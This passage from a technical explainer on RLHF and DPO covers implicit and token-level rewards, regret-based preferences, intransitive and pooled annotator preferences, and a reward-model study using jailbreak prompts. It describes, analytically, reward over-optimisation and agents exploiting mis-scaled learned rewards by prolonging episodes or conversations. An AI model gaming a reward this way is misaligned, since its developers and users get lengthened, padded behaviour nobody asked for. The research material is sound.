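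Liu and colleagues argue that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the KL penalty isn't needed to keep the reward reliable. The *DAPO* team adds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and maths problems, was trained without the penalty because the policy and a reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs.

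Whether a KL penalty helps depends on the task and the set-up. In Shah and colleagues' test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, training on fresh samples worked best without a penalty, but training on stale samples needed one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in domains such as mathematics, but that other domains benefit from different strengths. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. That term penalised moving away from the policy that had generated the latest samples, so it stabilised the updates without tying the policy to a fixed reference model.

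Without a KL penalty, there is no longer a unique optimal policy from which to infer the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct answers. The implicit reward also has no scale, because β is zero.

If a run stops early, the log-ratios between the final and starting models depend on each answer's starting probability as well as its reward. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.6. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a policy-gradient step changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. One step of size 1 raises the probabilities of the correct answers to 0.383 and 0.113. The log-ratios are 0.24 and 0.12, as if the more common answer had received about twice the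 reward, although the rewards are equal. With the intended reverse-KL penalty, the optimal policy would have kept the two correct answers at their original ratio of three to one.

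## Is the learned quantity a reward, an advantage or something else?

A language model writes one token at a time, so the implicit reward of a response is the sum of β log(π/π_ref) over its tokens. Developers also use the per-token terms separately, for instance to find the step where a maths solution goes wrong. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper, derives what each term measures at the RLHF optimum.

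### Value and advantage

Let s be the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The value V(s) measures the reward still to come from that point. Under the KL-penalised objective, it is a soft average over the reference model's continuations:

V(s) = β log (average of exp(reward still to come/β)).

V(s) is β log Z(x) at the start of a response and zero after the last token. The advantage of a token a is its reward plus the change in value it causes, r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the text s followed by a.

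The first section's formula for the optimal policy also holds for a single token. The token's own reward plus the value of what follows takes the place of the reward, and exp(V(s)/β) is the partition function:

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β) / exp(V(s)/β).

Taking logarithms gives

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Each token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is therefore its advantage. The intermediate values cancel when we sum these advantages over a response, because each value is added once and subtracted once. The sum is the total reward minus the value at the start, r(x,y) − β log Z(x), which is the implicit reward of the whole response.

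Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the reference model gives each option a probability of 1/2. Suppose also that β = 1, and that the reward is 2 for A followed by C and 0 for the other three responses.

| Token | Own reward | Value before | Value after | Score (log-ratio) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
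| B | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.19 |
| C after A | 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| D after A | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | 0.12 |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 each |

The reward comes only with the second token, but A gets almost half of the credit because the reward can still be obtained after choosing A. The two scores add up to 1.05, which is 2 minus log Z.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value is calculated for the best possible continuation, so the best action has an advantage of exactly zero and every other action has a negative advantage. DPO's scores approach this pattern as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, A and C both score 0.07 and B scores −1.86.

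The paper's title refers to the Q-function, which gives the total value of taking an action in a state. Rafailov and colleagues include β log π_ref(a|s) in their Q-function, so the logits of any language model are a Q-function for some reward. This is true even of badly trained models, as is the lemma that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

### What comparisons leave open about token rewards

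Comparisons of complete responses depend only on total rewards, so they can't show how the reward is spread over the tokens. In all three rows below, the total reward for A followed by C is 2 higher than for every other response.

| Token rewards | A | C after A | D after A | B | C or D after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid in advance | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
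| DPO's log-ratios | 0.48 | 0.57 | −1.43 | −0.95 | 0 |

The rows differ by the potential shaping described earlier, which here adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward. Shaping left one arbitrary number per prompt when the reward was for a whole response, but it leaves one for every unfinished text when each token has its own reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward up to shaping, provided both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end. Among the equivalent rewards, DPO represents the one with Φ = V, because the next-token probabilities must add up to one at every point and only Φ = V makes them do so.

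Shaping doesn't change the optimal policy if a new policy is trained with the token scores as rewards, summed over complete responses. But if that training uses the same reference model and β as DPO, its optimum is the DPO policy. The only possible gain is faster learning, because feedback arrives before the response ends.

Other uses depend on the shaping. If a developer discounts the second token's score by a factor of 0.9, A followed by D totals −0.81, while a response that begins with B stays at −0.95, although both earn no reward. Scoring each response by its worst token also separates these two, at −1.43 and −0.95. If the reward were given at the end, worst-token scoring would give all four responses a score of zero, including the best one.

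The potential also has to stay the same throughout training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) assumes a fixed potential when it states the guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies. Token scores from a model that is still training don't meet that condition.

When a language-model agent acts, a website or user may respond unpredictably. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The log-ratio for that action is the same in both cases, because the policy chose it before the outcome was known. The sum of the log-ratios therefore no longer equals the reward received minus a constant. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that recovering the exact reward would require the value function, which the two models' probabilities alone do not provide.

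### Token scores in practice

Rafailov and colleagues tested the token reading by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. One post was about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level position. When they changed a correct summary to say $250,000 and "management position", the token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative.

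Their theory also predicts that searching for a high-reward response is equivalent to searching for one to which the DPO policy assigns high probability. Keeping five candidate texts during generation instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers took as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward.

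The same paper offers an explanation for why preferred responses become less likely during DPO training. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own responses, is −β KL(π_ref||π), which is never positive. If the reference model has learned to imitate the preferred responses, DPO should therefore make those responses less likely on average. This can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues saw large falls in base models that hadn't been fine-tuned to imitate them.

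Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use log-ratios to judge the steps of maths solutions. They prove that the sum of the log-ratios up to any point equals

β log (average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's continuations),

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the complete response. This holds for any two language models, however anyone trained them. The researchers call the result an exact expectation, but it is a soft average. After A in the example, the soft average of the true reward is 1.43, while the plain average is 1.

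The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths questions with eight solutions each, using only labels for the final answers. Using the trained model's step scores to pick the best of 64 solutions worked better than using Math-Shepherd, a method that estimates a label for each step by sampling many continuations. Collecting those step labels took 38.8 times as much computation as training on whole answers, and adding them to the new method brought no improvement. The researchers scored each solution by its worst step, so the result depends on the particular way log-ratios shape the reward across steps. The version trained with KTO was the worst at judging solutions, but it was the only one that improved at solving problems itself.

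The identity gives accurate rewards for unfinished text only if the whole-response rewards are accurate for all the continuations that matter. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that training constrains the log-ratio only on complete responses, but developers then evaluate it partway through a response. The log-ratio is also still sensitive to wording, as described earlier, when it is used as a token score.

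*Se-DPO* (2026) found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards changed during DPO training, with limited overlap between the top 20% at earlier checkpoints and the top 20% at the end. In a separate run of its own method, which learns a weight for each token, 33.6% of the early top 20% remained there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

### When people judge decisions instead of rewards

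Bradley–Terry models of behaviour over several steps usually assume that people compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. A two-step clip of it walking towards the goal and another of it walking away both have a total reward of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, assume that people judge by regret, which measures how much worse the agent did than it could have. In a predictable environment,

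regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the ordinary value, with the best possible continuation. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent must also walk back. The predicted preference for the first is now 98%.

Regret is the negative of the sum of the advantages along a clip. The standard loss fits a function g so that the difference between two clips' sums of g predicts which clip people choose. The best g is the reward if people judge by summed reward, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. The code is the same either way. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which regret predicted a set of human choices better than summed reward did.

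Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the same optimal policies as the true reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so no policy can earn more than zero in total, and a policy that always takes a best action earns zero. The optimal policies also no longer depend on the discount factor, because later rewards are never positive.

A learned advantage can fail as a reward because adding a constant to every step does not change comparisons between clips of equal length, so those comparisons cannot determine the constant. If the learned advantage of the best action is 0.1 instead of 0, an agent that treats it as a reward receives 0.1 for each extra step and may never finish. If it is −0.1, the agent may finish too early. An agent that takes the action with the highest learned advantage is unaffected.

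Knox and colleagues expected the outcome to depend on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If any loop has a positive total, an agent maximising the sum will circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, it will head for an exit. In 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, the two kinds of agent performed differently in 75. This rule correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of these, and in the other two both were close to optimal.

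Two remedies reduce the problem. Subtracting the highest learned advantage in each state removed the difference between the agents, but it could change the optimal policy if people had actually judged by summed reward. Extending the training clips with zero-reward steps after the end of the task moved the highest advantages towards zero but did not fix them at zero. In a separate test, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. All the preferences in these experiments came from the regret formula, so the results assume that people judge by regret and do not test it.

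### What this implies for chat models

The developers of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 fitted a reward to single replies and then trained the model to maximise it for each reply separately. In a conversation with several turns, this ignores how a reply affects later turns, a decision that Knox and colleagues call unexplained. But if raters judge by regret, the learned score is the advantage of a reply, which already includes its effects on the rest of the conversation, so maximising it one reply at a time is correct.

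This advantage is defined for a whole reply within a conversation, whereas Rafailov and colleagues define theirs for a token within a reply. The regret reading changes nothing for a single-turn conversation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the regret and summed-reward models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance.

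The distinction would matter if developers added up the scores over a conversation. If the best reply always scored 0.5, a model trained on the sum would score higher by prolonging every conversation, although the comparisons provided no evidence that anyone wanted longer conversations.

"Regret" has more than one definition. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that the optimal advantage assumes perfect behaviour after the action, although the policy that produced the clip may have continued badly. A second definition takes that policy's later behaviour into account. In the two-token example, choosing A has an optimal advantage of zero. But if the reference model writes the next token, A is worth 1 on average instead of the attainable 2, so its regret under the second definition is 1. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026)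 builds a DPO-like method on this second definition.

### Preferences that no single score fits

Rewards and advantages are both scores whose differences predict choices, and some preferences fit no such score. Let f(y₁,y₂) be the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂. Wills and colleagues prove that a score exists exactly when

f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁) = 0

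for every triangle of responses. Score differences always pass this test because each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1 instead of the 0 that Bradley–Terry requires. To fit the model with the first two preferences unchanged, people would have to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, DPO fits implicit rewards that differ by 0.68 between A and B and between B and C.

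| Pair | People's preference | DPO's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 66% |
| B over C | 73% | 66% |
| A over C | 73% | 80% |

The average loss is 0.593, and no network can reduce it to the 0.582 that the true percentages would give. The ranking is still right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the misfit.

The score that fits such preferences with the least squared error is each response's average log-odds of being preferred to a response from the model that generated the pairs. For A, B and C this gives 0.67, 0 and −0.67, almost the same as DPO's values. DPO's score then measures how strongly a response is preferred to typical alternatives, and it can change when the alternatives do. Wills and colleagues leave to future work a practical way to estimate the violation from data, so their theory doesn't show how large it is in real datasets.

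Cycles are more damaging. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, DPO gives all three responses the same implicit reward and leaves the policy at the reference model, as it would if nobody had any preference. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each other pair, A gets the highest reward, 0.29, while C gets 0 and B gets −0.29. If B and C are compared most often instead, B gets the highest reward.

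Conversely, data can fit Bradley–Terry perfectly without reflecting any person's reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider pairs in which one source writes the winner and another independently writes the loser. The score that fits such pairs is

r(x,y) = log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the two sources' distributions. If a strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weak one with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the rewards are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. The pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, with winners from a large Qwen model and losers from a small one, have this structure. A reward learned from such pairs measures how much more typical a response is of the larger model, whether or not people would like it better.

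### Pooling people with different criteria

Most datasets combine the choices of many annotators without giving the model the annotators' identities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls any such unrecorded influence, including the annotator's identity, instructions and mood, "hidden context". The paper proves that if every pair of responses is equally common in the data, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which each beats the others.

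The proof uses the fact that, at the lowest loss, the average win rate the model predicts for each response equals its average win rate in the data. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their average win rates in the data.

This order can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The fitted rewards are 0 for B, −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C. Without C in the data, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. Strategic annotators could exploit this. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, A would have the highest average.

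The argument also works when one model writes both responses independently. The count then becomes the average win rate against that model's responses, which is IPO's reward. With unlimited data and unrestricted policies, the implicit rewards of DPO and IPO therefore rank responses in the same order even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, although the differences in reward between responses are not the same.

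Borda counts don't measure how strongly people prefer a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and makes the response worse by 1 for everyone else. Mentioning it has an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of users prefer the response without it, so that response gets a reward 1.39 higher. The difference in reward would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 to the low-income users.

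The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. The fitted ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if the hidden influences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case violates that condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

One study trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. It then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (one designed to get around safety training) above a safe answer.

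| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. Annotators with different instructions disagree most about answers that are both helpful and harmful, so those answers get a wide distribution. The cautious score is the value that a response exceeds with 99% probability. Using this score cut the preference for harmful answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so the table shows only which responses the reward models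 score higher.
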